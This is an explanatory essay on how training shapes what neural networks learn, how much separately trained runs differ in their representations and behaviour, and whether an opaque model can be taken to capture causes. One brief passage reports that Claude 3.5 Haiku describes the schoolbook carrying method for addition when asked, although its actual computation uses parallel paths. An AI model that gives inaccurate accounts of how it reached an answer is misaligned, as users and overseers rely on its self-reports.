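# How training shapes what a neural network learns, and whether an opaque model can be assumed to capture causes

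## What does it mean for a model to capture a cause, and what kind of transparency is in question?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input (an image, a sentence, a patient's record) into an output (a label, a next word, an estimate of risk). What it computes depends on its weights, adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, that a computer sets by fitting them to examples. People choose the form of the function and the method of fitting, but nobody writes the rules the fitted function follows, and usually nobody can say afterwards what they are. Scientists and doctors still use such networks, and many hope that a network that predicts an outcome well has also picked up what causes it. Philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anyone may assume this of a network whose rules nobody knows.

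### How a network comes by its weights

A neural network is built from neurons. In Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a neuron is a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, so its output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b). In the simplest common design, the neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the input. The architecture is the fixed layout of the network, which includes the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the connections between neurons, and the choice of σ. It defines a set of possible networks that share a structure and differ in their weights (Stein and Raidl, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity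 in Machine Learning*, 2026), and training selects one of them as the model.

To train a network, researchers need examples with known answers and a loss function, which scores how far an output is from the right answer. A simple loss function is the squared difference, which gives a loss of 0.09 if the network outputs 0.7 where the answer is 1. As the reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes, training starts from small random weights. In gradient descent, the computer then calculates, for all the weights at once, whether slightly increasing each one would raise or lower the average loss, and moves each a small step in the direction that lowers it. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples, and the steps repeat over many passes through the data until a stopping rule is met, for instance when the loss has fallen far enough. The training procedure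 is everything that turns an architecture into a trained model: the data and their order, the loss, the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent), the settings, the starting weights and the stopping rule. A training run is one execution of this procedure.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers keep some data back and measure accuracy on that data, which is called a held-out test. If the network does well, they accept it and usually put it to use. Otherwise, they change the settings and train again. Petersen and Zech explain that the test assumes the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A good score is therefore evidence about performance in conditions like those of training, but not direct evidence about performance in other conditions.

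*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) lists several sources of chance in training: the starting weights, the order of the batches, random alterations of the training data, and dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training). Hardware and software add a little more, since parallel processors may sum numbers in a varying order and round them differently. A random seed is a number that fixes the intended sources of chance, so that, with some exceptions, runs with the same seed on the same system give the same result. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments in image classification and time-series forecasting with 100 seeds each, 18,600 runs in all. Every experiment gave a spread of scores, often a lopsided one, so a single published accuracy figure is one draw from such a spread. The forecasting models produced nearly three times as many badly underperforming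 outliers as the image classifiers.

The effects of different sources of chance in training overlap. For language models with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the final loss of 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order vary, 0.0076 when only the starting weights do and 0.0072 when only the order does. Each estimate rests on just five models, so the exact ranking means little, but either source alone evidently produces most of the variation. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in a model that generates images, and a control with all seeds fixed showed that the differences came from the intended random draws rather than rounding errors.

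In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of small changes by removing all other randomness from training. They trained a network up to a certain point, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights. The same change had no such effect later in training, and networks already trained on another task were far more stable from the start. The sensitivity therefore comes from the early phase of training itself and would remain if engineers removed every source of noise.

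None of this yet shows that two runs end with different ways of computing an answer. Different weights can give exactly the same function, as Petersen and Zech point out. The simplest example is swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, which changes the list of weights but not the computation. Because weights can differ so easily, the evidence that matters concerns representations, behaviour and method.

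### Two algorithms, and three things one might know about them

Gradient descent is a learning algorithm that people wrote and can state in a few lines. It produces a learned algorithm, the procedure by which the trained network turns inputs into outputs, which nobody wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses parallel paths. One estimates the sum, another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. No engineer programmed this method, and the model doesn't report it when a user asks how it got the answer. It describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one instead. Anthropic cautions that its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so this account of the two paths may be incomplete.

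In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) grants that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can inspect every weight. But inspecting the weights does not provide an intelligible reading of how they work together. To specify what is missing, Duede uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of knowledge about a computer system, from *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*.

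Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Creel uses genetic programming as an example of a process that can produce programs without it. A computer assembles programs from fragments, keeps those that do best at a task, and randomly swaps and mutates their parts over many rounds. The winning program may work well even though no one who reads it can understand its logic.

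Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same quantity with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results, which exposed coding errors previously unknown to their field. They had known what the programs should compute, but not everything about how the code did it.

Run transparency concerns a single execution of a program, on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Creel argues that having one of the three kinds of transparency does not guarantee having another.

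The dispute over trained networks is about functional transparency. Creel allows that, at least in a smaller network, someone with the weights and an input could trace every neuron's response and in that sense know how the code works, but they still wouldn't know why the network classifies as it does. Duede also denies that networks are structurally transparent, because it is unclear how the weights implement whatever algorithm the network has learned. Both agree that the learned algorithm is unknown.

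The term "algorithmic transparency" is used in more than one sense. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses it for knowledge of the learning algorithm. For a linear model, Lipton observes, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, but deep learning offers no such guarantee. Creel notes in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it, and that Lipton's phrase refers to the first. Creel's own term, "functional transparency", covers both, though Creel invites readers to subdivide it where that helps. Stein and Raidl make a similar distinction between "learning opacity", under which they place Lipton's usage, and "prediction opacity". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's framework by name but defines algorithmic transparency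 as openness of the process from input to output. In what follows, algorithmic transparency means knowledge of the learned algorithm, which is Creel's functional transparency applied to the trained network.

### What makes a connection causal

When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm often follows, so the needle is a good predictor of storms. But if someone opens the case and pushes the needle down, the weather doesn't change. The drop in pressure is a common cause of the reading and the storm, and the reading does not cause the storm.

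Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, bases a definition of causation on this contrast. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change in X that cuts X off from whatever normally governs it and can affect Y only through X. X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Lowering a barometer's needle by lowering the air pressure is not an intervention in this sense, because the pressure also affects the storm by a route that bypasses the needle. Setting the needle by hand can also fail to qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the pressure and sets the needle to match, which preserves the correlation between needle and storms even though it isn't causal. Setting the needle with a randomising device would break the correlation. The computer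 scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention that lowers the needle as do(needle low). The probability of a storm given do(needle low) is the same as the ordinary probability of a storm, while the probability given that the needle *is* low is different.

The interventionist definition concerns what would happen if the intervention took place, even if nobody performs it or could. It does not explain causation in terms of something more basic, since "intervention" is itself a causal notion, and some philosophers prefer theories on which a cause must transmit something physical, such as energy, to its effect. The interventionist definition is the useful one for the question about neural networks, because people who want causes from a model generally want to know what will happen when they act.

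Suppose that X causes Y and Y causes Z, or instead that Y causes both X and Z. Woodward notes that, on a standard assumption linking causes to probabilities, both arrangements imply the same pattern of dependence, in which all three variables are correlated but X and Z become independent once the value of Y is known. The arrangements differ only under intervention. Changing Y from outside changes X if Y is the common cause, but not if X causes Y. A network trained only on passive records of the three variables therefore has no statistical evidence of which arrangement produced them.

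### Three claims about a model

"The model captures the causes" can mean several things, and three claims are best kept separate. The weakest is that the model predicts well, as a barometer does, and this is the claim that a held-out test supports.

A stronger claim is that the model relies on variables that cause the outcome. This is true of a storm predictor that uses air pressure but not of one that uses the position of a barometer's needle, even though the two may score identically. Algorithmic transparency would not make the needle a cause of storms. A one-line formula that predicts storms from the needle's position is perfectly transparent, and the benefit is that anyone can see what the prediction is based on.

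A still stronger claim is that the model's internal steps correspond to the causal structure of the world. An example that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues (2015) shows why this requires more than using the right variables. Their model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who could wait, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

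By Woodward's definition, asthma was a cause of survival in those hospitals because it led to more treatment, though many accounts treat this as correlation without causation. Suppose asthma adds 2 units of treatment, asthma in itself raises the risk of death by 1 point, and each unit of treatment lowers it by 3. The total effect of asthma is then 1 − (2 × 3) = −5 points. A model that subtracts 5 points for asthma predicts well, relies on a real cause, and correctly predicts what would happen if a patient developed asthma while doctors carried on as before. But without the extra treatment, the true effect is +1. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the general form as two systems of equations that agree on every observed correlation, only one of which contains the intermediate link. To get the hospital's decision right, a model would need a step that represents treatment, and its output would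 have to depend on that step as survival depends on treatment.

Researchers can look for such steps by intervening on the network. When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's researchers can replace the internal features for Texas with those for California, and the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that, inside the model, the intermediate step is a cause of the output, but checking whether that step matches anything outside the model takes separate knowledge of the world.

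Which claim a user needs depends on how they will use the model. Forecasting a storm requires only good prediction, as long as conditions stay the same, but a hospital that changes its treatment on a model's advice needs much more. The usual test measures only prediction. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changes in starting weights and data order did not change accuracy on familiar data but did change it on unfamiliar data, in extreme cases by more than 90 per cent. If one training procedure can lead to different learned algorithms with the same test score, a user cannot tell from the score which one their model learned.

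## How different are the representations that separate training runs learn?

To find out how two networks with the same test score differ, researchers can compare their representations of the same inputs. They check whether two photographs that produce similar activity in one network also produce similar activity in the other. They can't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the fifth neuron of one has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of the other, and one network may use twenty neurons for what the other does with one.

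### How to compare two representations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare computer models with recordings from the brain. To compare two neural networks, researchers give both the same set of inputs and record the activity of one layer in each. For each network, they then calculate the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, which produces a table of distances. The two tables have the same rows and columns even if the layers have different numbers of neurons, and the correlation between the tables measures how similar the representations are.

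Machine-learning researchers more often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its linear version starts by subtracting from each neuron's activity that neuron's average over all the inputs. The next step is a table K with an entry for each pair of inputs, which comes from multiplying their two activity patterns neuron by neuron and adding the products. For networks A and B, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

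CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and ‖K_A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K_A. The score is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the products add up to 0.

As an example, network A is shown four pictures: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. It has two neurons, one for shape (+1 for square, −1 for circle) and one for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The entries in its table are 2 for a picture paired with itself, 0 for two pictures that share one property, and −2 for two that share neither.

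Network B is a rotated copy of A. Its two neurons give the sum and the difference of A's neurons, each divided by √2. Neither neuron represents shape or colour alone, but B's table is identical to A's, so CKA(A, B) = 1. Network C stores only the shape, and its table has a 1 for two pictures of the same shape and a −1 otherwise. The products of A's and C's entries add up to 16, while ‖K_A‖ is √32 and ‖K_C‖ is 4, so CKA(A, C) = 16 / (√32 × 4), or about 0.71. Network D stores only the colour. The products of C's and D's entries add up to 0, so CKA(C, D) = 0.

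RSA gives different numbers for the same networks. With straight-line distances, the correlation is 1 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and −0.5 for C and D. Some studies square the correlation, which gives 0.25 both for A and C and for C and D, even though C and D store nothing in common. This example is extreme because it has only four inputs, but it shows why a score of 0.7 can mean different amounts of agreement on different measures.

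### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and all ten reached between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent accuracy. They then applied RSA to 1,000 test images, which gives 499,500 distances per table, and squared the correlations between the tables. A score of 0.44 means that two networks share 44 per cent of the variance in their distances.

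The networks were very similar in the first layer, but similarity fell with depth and reached 44 per cent in the last layer. In a second architecture it fell to 71 per cent. Similarity among ten copies of AlexNet, a network for larger photographs, dropped to 62 per cent in one late layer but rose to 84 per cent in the layer just before the output. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks from the same seed on two halves of CIFAR-10 that had no image in common. Similarity fell about as much, so the starting weights, which carry no information about the task, had roughly as much effect as the choice of photographs.

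Mehrer and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objective, which does little to constrain how images are arranged within a category. A classifier has to separate cats from ships to get a low loss, but which cats lie close to which other cats makes little difference. When the researchers averaged the activity for each category and compared only the ten averages, the networks shared 88 per cent of the variance, so most of the disagreement was about the arrangement within categories. The networks were most alike after the first pass through the data and became less alike as their accuracy rose. Dropout at a rate of 60 per cent during training reduced the disagreement, raising similarity in the last layer from 44 to about 65 per cent.

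The figure of 44 per cent depends heavily on the measure of distance. It comes from correlation distance, which ignores the overall strength of the activity. Straight-line distance gives 74 per cent for the same layer of the same networks, perhaps because the networks share large differences in overall strength that outweigh finer ones. Similarity fell with depth for every distance the researchers tried, so the fall is much more certain than its size.

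Separately trained networks can also differ in their answers. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025) used three tasks: recognising objects, reading digits, and judging the orientation of a striped pattern. For each architecture, they trained as many networks as there were people in a matching human experiment (36, 60 and 20), with different starting weights but otherwise identical training. All the networks reached similar accuracy. The researchers tested them on new images and correlated their responses image by image. The average correlation between two networks ranged from 0.20 to 0.84 across measures of behaviour including accuracy, confidence and reaction time. At the low end, one network's response to an image barely helps predict another's.

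Some of the networks were reliably better than others, or consistently favoured certain answers. *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* reports that, in a digit task with 60 people, a network that resembled a particular person in accuracy also tended to resemble that person in confidence and response time. Random noise in the outputs would not produce this pattern, so at least some of the variation between networks is a lasting property of each network.

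### What early training leaves behind

Kwok and colleagues showed that changing one weight early in training can send two copies of a network to different solutions. They also compared the copies' representations using an angular version of CKA, in which 0 means identical and a right angle means unrelated. Earlier and larger changes led to greater differences between the representations in the final layers.

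The two copies might have learned the same function and differ only in the order of their neurons. To test this, Kwok and colleagues searched for the reordering that best matched one copy's weights to the other's, but it did not lower the barrier between them (the rise in loss between their final weights). A better search might find a reordering that does, but they think this is unlikely because the same method lowers barriers between networks that start from different weights. They also averaged the outputs of the two copies. For the image classifiers they trained from scratch, the average was more accurate when the representations differed more. Averaging helps when networks make different mistakes, so this is evidence that the differences in representation affect the networks' answers. The pattern did not hold for a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) that they trained from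 pre-trained weights.

Longer warm-up (a period of small steps at the start of training) and wider, shallower networks made training more stable, but even combining them did not eliminate the early sensitivity. For some language models, longer pre-training on general text made later training on a specific task less stable.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether extensive shared training removes differences created by earlier training. The experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that even very small networks can classify. Two networks started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behaviour once both networks reached 97 per cent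 accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 steps of common training. At that point their average CKA over two chosen layers was about 0.86, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers to about 3 per cent of test images. Since each network was wrong on only about 1.5 per cent, they seem to have made mostly different mistakes. Mutlu continued the common phase to 50,000 steps for five pairs, and their average CKA fell slightly, from 0.85 at 10,000 steps to 0.81, but five pairs are too few to establish a downward trend. The effect also appeared when both early tasks used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated, so it does not depend on learning some digits before others.

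Mutlu also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the digit from a layer's activity while the network stays fixed. With 500 labelled examples per digit, probes on the two networks of a pair differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average, and with 50 the difference was 0.58 points. Both networks had therefore kept the information needed for the task, but it was slightly easier to extract from one than from the other. These results show that the order of training can have a lasting effect, but they come from one small architecture on one easy dataset, so they do not show how large the effect would be in a modern system.

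Other parts of the training procedure also affect how far runs diverge. In *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) found that smaller learning rates (the size of each step) and larger batches went with more similar representations and less variation in predictions. They distinguish representational multiplicity, where equally accurate models have different internal patterns, from predictive multiplicity, where the models give different answers. Two networks that answer the same input differently must differ somewhere inside. Heljakka and colleagues also argue the converse, that networks that differ inside will answer some possible input differently, even if no test has found one. This is not always true, because a layer can contain a neuron whose output the later layers ignore, and two networks could differ only in that neuron and still give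 the same answer to every input.

### Language models trained from different seeds

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. Training a language model many times is expensive, but van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) did it for five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. The seeds changed both the starting weights and which examples went into each batch.

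By most of the researchers' measures, training was stable. Accuracy rose along similar paths for nearly all seeds, and only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers. Individual answers varied more. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, measured with Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where two models would agree by chance a quarter of the time, this means they give the same answer to about five questions in eight. These models are weak by current standards and probably guess at many questions, so some of the disagreement may reflect uncertainty rather than different knowledge.

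Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the models, including parts of speech, sentence structure, sentiment and topic. The probes did about equally well whatever the seed, and the researchers conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the same information is available in each model. Mutlu's pairs also had nearly identical probe scores, but their CKA was well below 1. *PolyPythias* includes a geometric measure, the angle between probes, but uses it only to compare successive stages of one run.

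Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They studied a two-layer language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words). For each piece of text and each head, they calculated a susceptibility, which measures how the prediction of the next word varies with the head's contribution to overall performance when the weights shift slightly. They then drew a two-dimensional map that places pieces of text with similar susceptibilities close together.

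In four runs with different starting weights and data order, the same types of text, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases, tended to end up in the same parts of the map. Wang and colleagues call the overall structure and its development "remarkably similar" across seeds, while noting some differences. They judged this by comparing pictures, and the mapping method does not preserve large-scale distances. A single direction also accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the main run, which would by itself make the map long and thin, so the repeated placement of text types is better evidence than the shape. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how the smallest Pythia model comes to separate the meanings of ambiguous words, and repeated the analysis across all of that model's seeds.

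### The case for convergence

Separately trained networks share some structure. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched neurons across image classifiers trained from different starting weights. Some features appeared reliably in every network, and others did not. Often a group of neurons in one network covered the same range of patterns as a group in another, even though the individual neurons did not match, as in networks A and B above. Kornblith and colleagues later found, according to Mehrer and colleagues, that trained networks resemble each other more than untrained ones do, even after training on different sets of images.

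The boldest claim comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, which proposes that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever the objective, the data or the modality (the kind of data, such as text or images). If a model trained only on text and a model trained only on images end up with similar representations, two runs of the same procedure should end up with even more similar ones, and not knowing what a particular run has learned would matter less.

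Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten pictures with the closest activity patterns in an image model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The average proportion that matched is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They found that it rises with the ability of the language model, but the score was modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used the same method and got 0.135 for one typical pair of models, an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

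### Does the convergence depend on the score?

In 2026 several groups re-examined this evidence and reached different conclusions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. They tend to have wider layers, and the CKA that two unrelated representations reach by chance grows roughly with the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. In the data for the hypothesis, this ratio went as high as 8. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

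Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair pictures with the wrong captions many times, and each time they repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best match. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated pairs exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, an original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

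After this correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, because chance agreement on that measure hardly depends on layer width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

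Koepke and colleagues doubt that the neighbour scores show even this much. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and often they aren't very close. A picture of a car can have the same nearest neighbour in two models because the set contains few other cars. In a much larger set, the nearest neighbour in an image model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if they kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the set. They take this as evidence that the models agree on broad categories, not on details.

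Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the larger sets, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse in agreement between images and text is at least partly an effect of scale. A fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger set, so small discrepancies are enough to replace a neighbour. That is true, but it also applies to pairs of the same kind, so it cannot explain why they kept so much more agreement.

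Koepke and colleagues also tested the predicted trend on 55 language models. As recent models improved on reasoning and knowledge tests, they did not become more similar to image models, but the trend partly continued when improvement was measured by plain language prediction. In a further experiment with long captions for photographs, the CKA between image and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level between two image models, while RSA reached only 51 to 58 per cent. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which activity varies most, and these mainly reflect broad categories. RSA, in the version used here, ranks all the distances, so it is also sensitive to disagreement about detail.

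*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 204 pairs of image and language models. Agreement fell substantially when the score required both models to give closely matching values for the similarity of two inputs, not just to link the same inputs. The advantage of more capable models also shrank.

Shi and colleagues question the correction that started the debate. Their analysis suggests that calibrating the best match over many layers can remove a trend, because the best score that shuffled data can reach depends on how many dimensions a model's activity effectively uses. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing any pair. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, halfway through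 the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question. That seems right, because a reasonable change in the correction can reverse the result.

Most of this dispute is about images and text. Comparisons within one kind of data are more relevant to two runs of the same procedure, and they favour convergence. In the photograph experiment, language models from different families ranked the distances within categories almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Two image models from the same family reached about 0.95, and two from different families about 0.82. Mehrer and colleagues squared their correlations, and on that scale 0.82 becomes 0.67, close to AlexNet's lowest value. Part of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of work therefore comes from how they report their results. The rest may come from the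 models, since Koepke and colleagues tested far larger networks with more varied training data. Much of that data comes from the internet, so the agreement may partly reflect shared sources.

The details of training probably determine which kinds of agreement to expect between runs. Shi and colleagues proved that for a linear autoencoder, a very simple network, the training procedure determines whether distances match from run to run. For another simplified model, they showed that two different objectives can produce distances that differ in size but have the same order. The proofs do not extend to ordinary networks, and several of the predictions failed when they tested them there.

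### What a similarity score leaves open

Even strong convergence would not show what the networks have converged on. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* takes the common target to be reality, or more exactly the probability distribution of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without an independent standard for what a representation is about, measured alignment may be no more than a shared spurious correlation. For example, two networks that both track a barometer's needle would align closely even if neither represented the air pressure that moves it.

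High scores can also hide differences that matter. Network C, which stores only the shape, has a CKA of 0.99995 with a network E that stores the shape at full strength and the colour at a tenth of that strength. Yet the colour is perfectly readable in E, and a large weight in the next layer would be enough to make E's answer depend on it, while C represents red and blue squares identically. Nearest-neighbour scores depend only on the order of distances, so they cannot distinguish a network that places two groups slightly apart from one that places them very far apart.

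Low scores can also mislead, by making networks seem less alike than they are. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match. With probes, Mutlu found nearly the same information in representations that had low CKA scores. Networks with a perfect score can still behave differently. Suppose networks A and B both store shape and colour and have a CKA of 1, but the later layers of A use only the shape and those of B only the colour. If every square in the training data is red and every circle blue, the two networks might give the same answers for all the training data but different answers for a blue square.

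## Do networks that give the same answers compute them in the same way?

Two networks can use the same method with different representations, just as two people can lay out a sum differently on paper and still do the same arithmetic. To compare methods directly, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out the whole learned algorithm. The task they have studied most is modular addition, in which counting starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so nine hours after 7 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, or (7 + 9) mod 12 = 4.

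Many experiments use a modulus of 59. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and has to give their sum modulo 59, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions. Researchers train it on some of these and hold back the rest for testing. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. For each label it learns an embedding, a list of values that represents the number in all later steps.

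### Numbers on a circle

After training, the embeddings often lie on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this structure. The number t sits at the angle w × t, where w = 360° × k / p. Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are arranged as on a clock face, in steps of 30°. With k = 5, the steps are 150°, so the numbers come in a different order around the circle, but twelve steps still lead back to the start. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies.

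Circles suit the task because angles also wrap around. On the clock face, 7 is at 210° and 9 is at 270°. Their sum is 480°, which is the same direction as 120°, the position of 4. But the network stores each point's coordinates (the cosine and sine of its angle), and adding coordinates does not add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways networks solve this problem.

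### The clock and the pizza

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in earlier work, adds the angles exactly. It uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a matching one for the sine. For 7 and 9, these give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, the coordinates of 4. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, for the right answer. The identities require multiplying one input by another, which a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can do with its attention mechanism. This mechanism sets how much information each position takes from the others.

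The pizza algorithm avoids multiplication by taking the midpoint between the two points. For 7 and 9, the midpoint lies at 240°. For 1 and 3, which also sum to 4, it lies at 60°, exactly opposite. In fact, the midpoints of all pairs that sum to 4 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has a line of its own. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. Doubling the angle does this, since 60° and 240° both double to the direction of 120°. The network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy for simple neurons to compute. The resulting score is

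|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers. The factor is 0.87 for 7 and 9, but it is 0 for 5 and 11, which also sum to 4. Those two are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores 0. A network that uses the pizza algorithm therefore needs other circles, on which such pairs are closer together.

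Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it weighted all positions equally. They used several tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one should have the same effect on the output. The similarity of the two effects was 0.99 in the fixed-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one.
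- In the pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer should depend on the distance between the numbers. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains all the variation, the fixed-attention network got 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.
- After the researchers removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed completely for pairs at certain distances. The standard network's errors on a single circle did not depend on distance.

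Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and standard. Networks with attention closer to fixed mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those with attention closer to standard used the clock, with a sharp transition in between. In wider networks, attention had to be closer to standard to produce the clock. The researchers attribute this to extra width strengthening the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. All of these networks answered every held-out question correctly.

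Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of the networks with two to four layers. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Their strict criterion for a circle might exclude networks that mixed two frequencies in one direction of their embeddings, so fewer networks probably used some other method than these figures imply.

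### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 7 + 9 on a 12-hour clock using only remainders. The sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4, so the answer is 0, 4 or 8. Only 4 is in both sets. Such sets are called cosets.

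A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that sit close together on one of the network's circles. A neuron that responds to one part of a circle narrows the answer down to such a set. Neurons for other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so they pick out other sets, and the right answer gets the most support overall.

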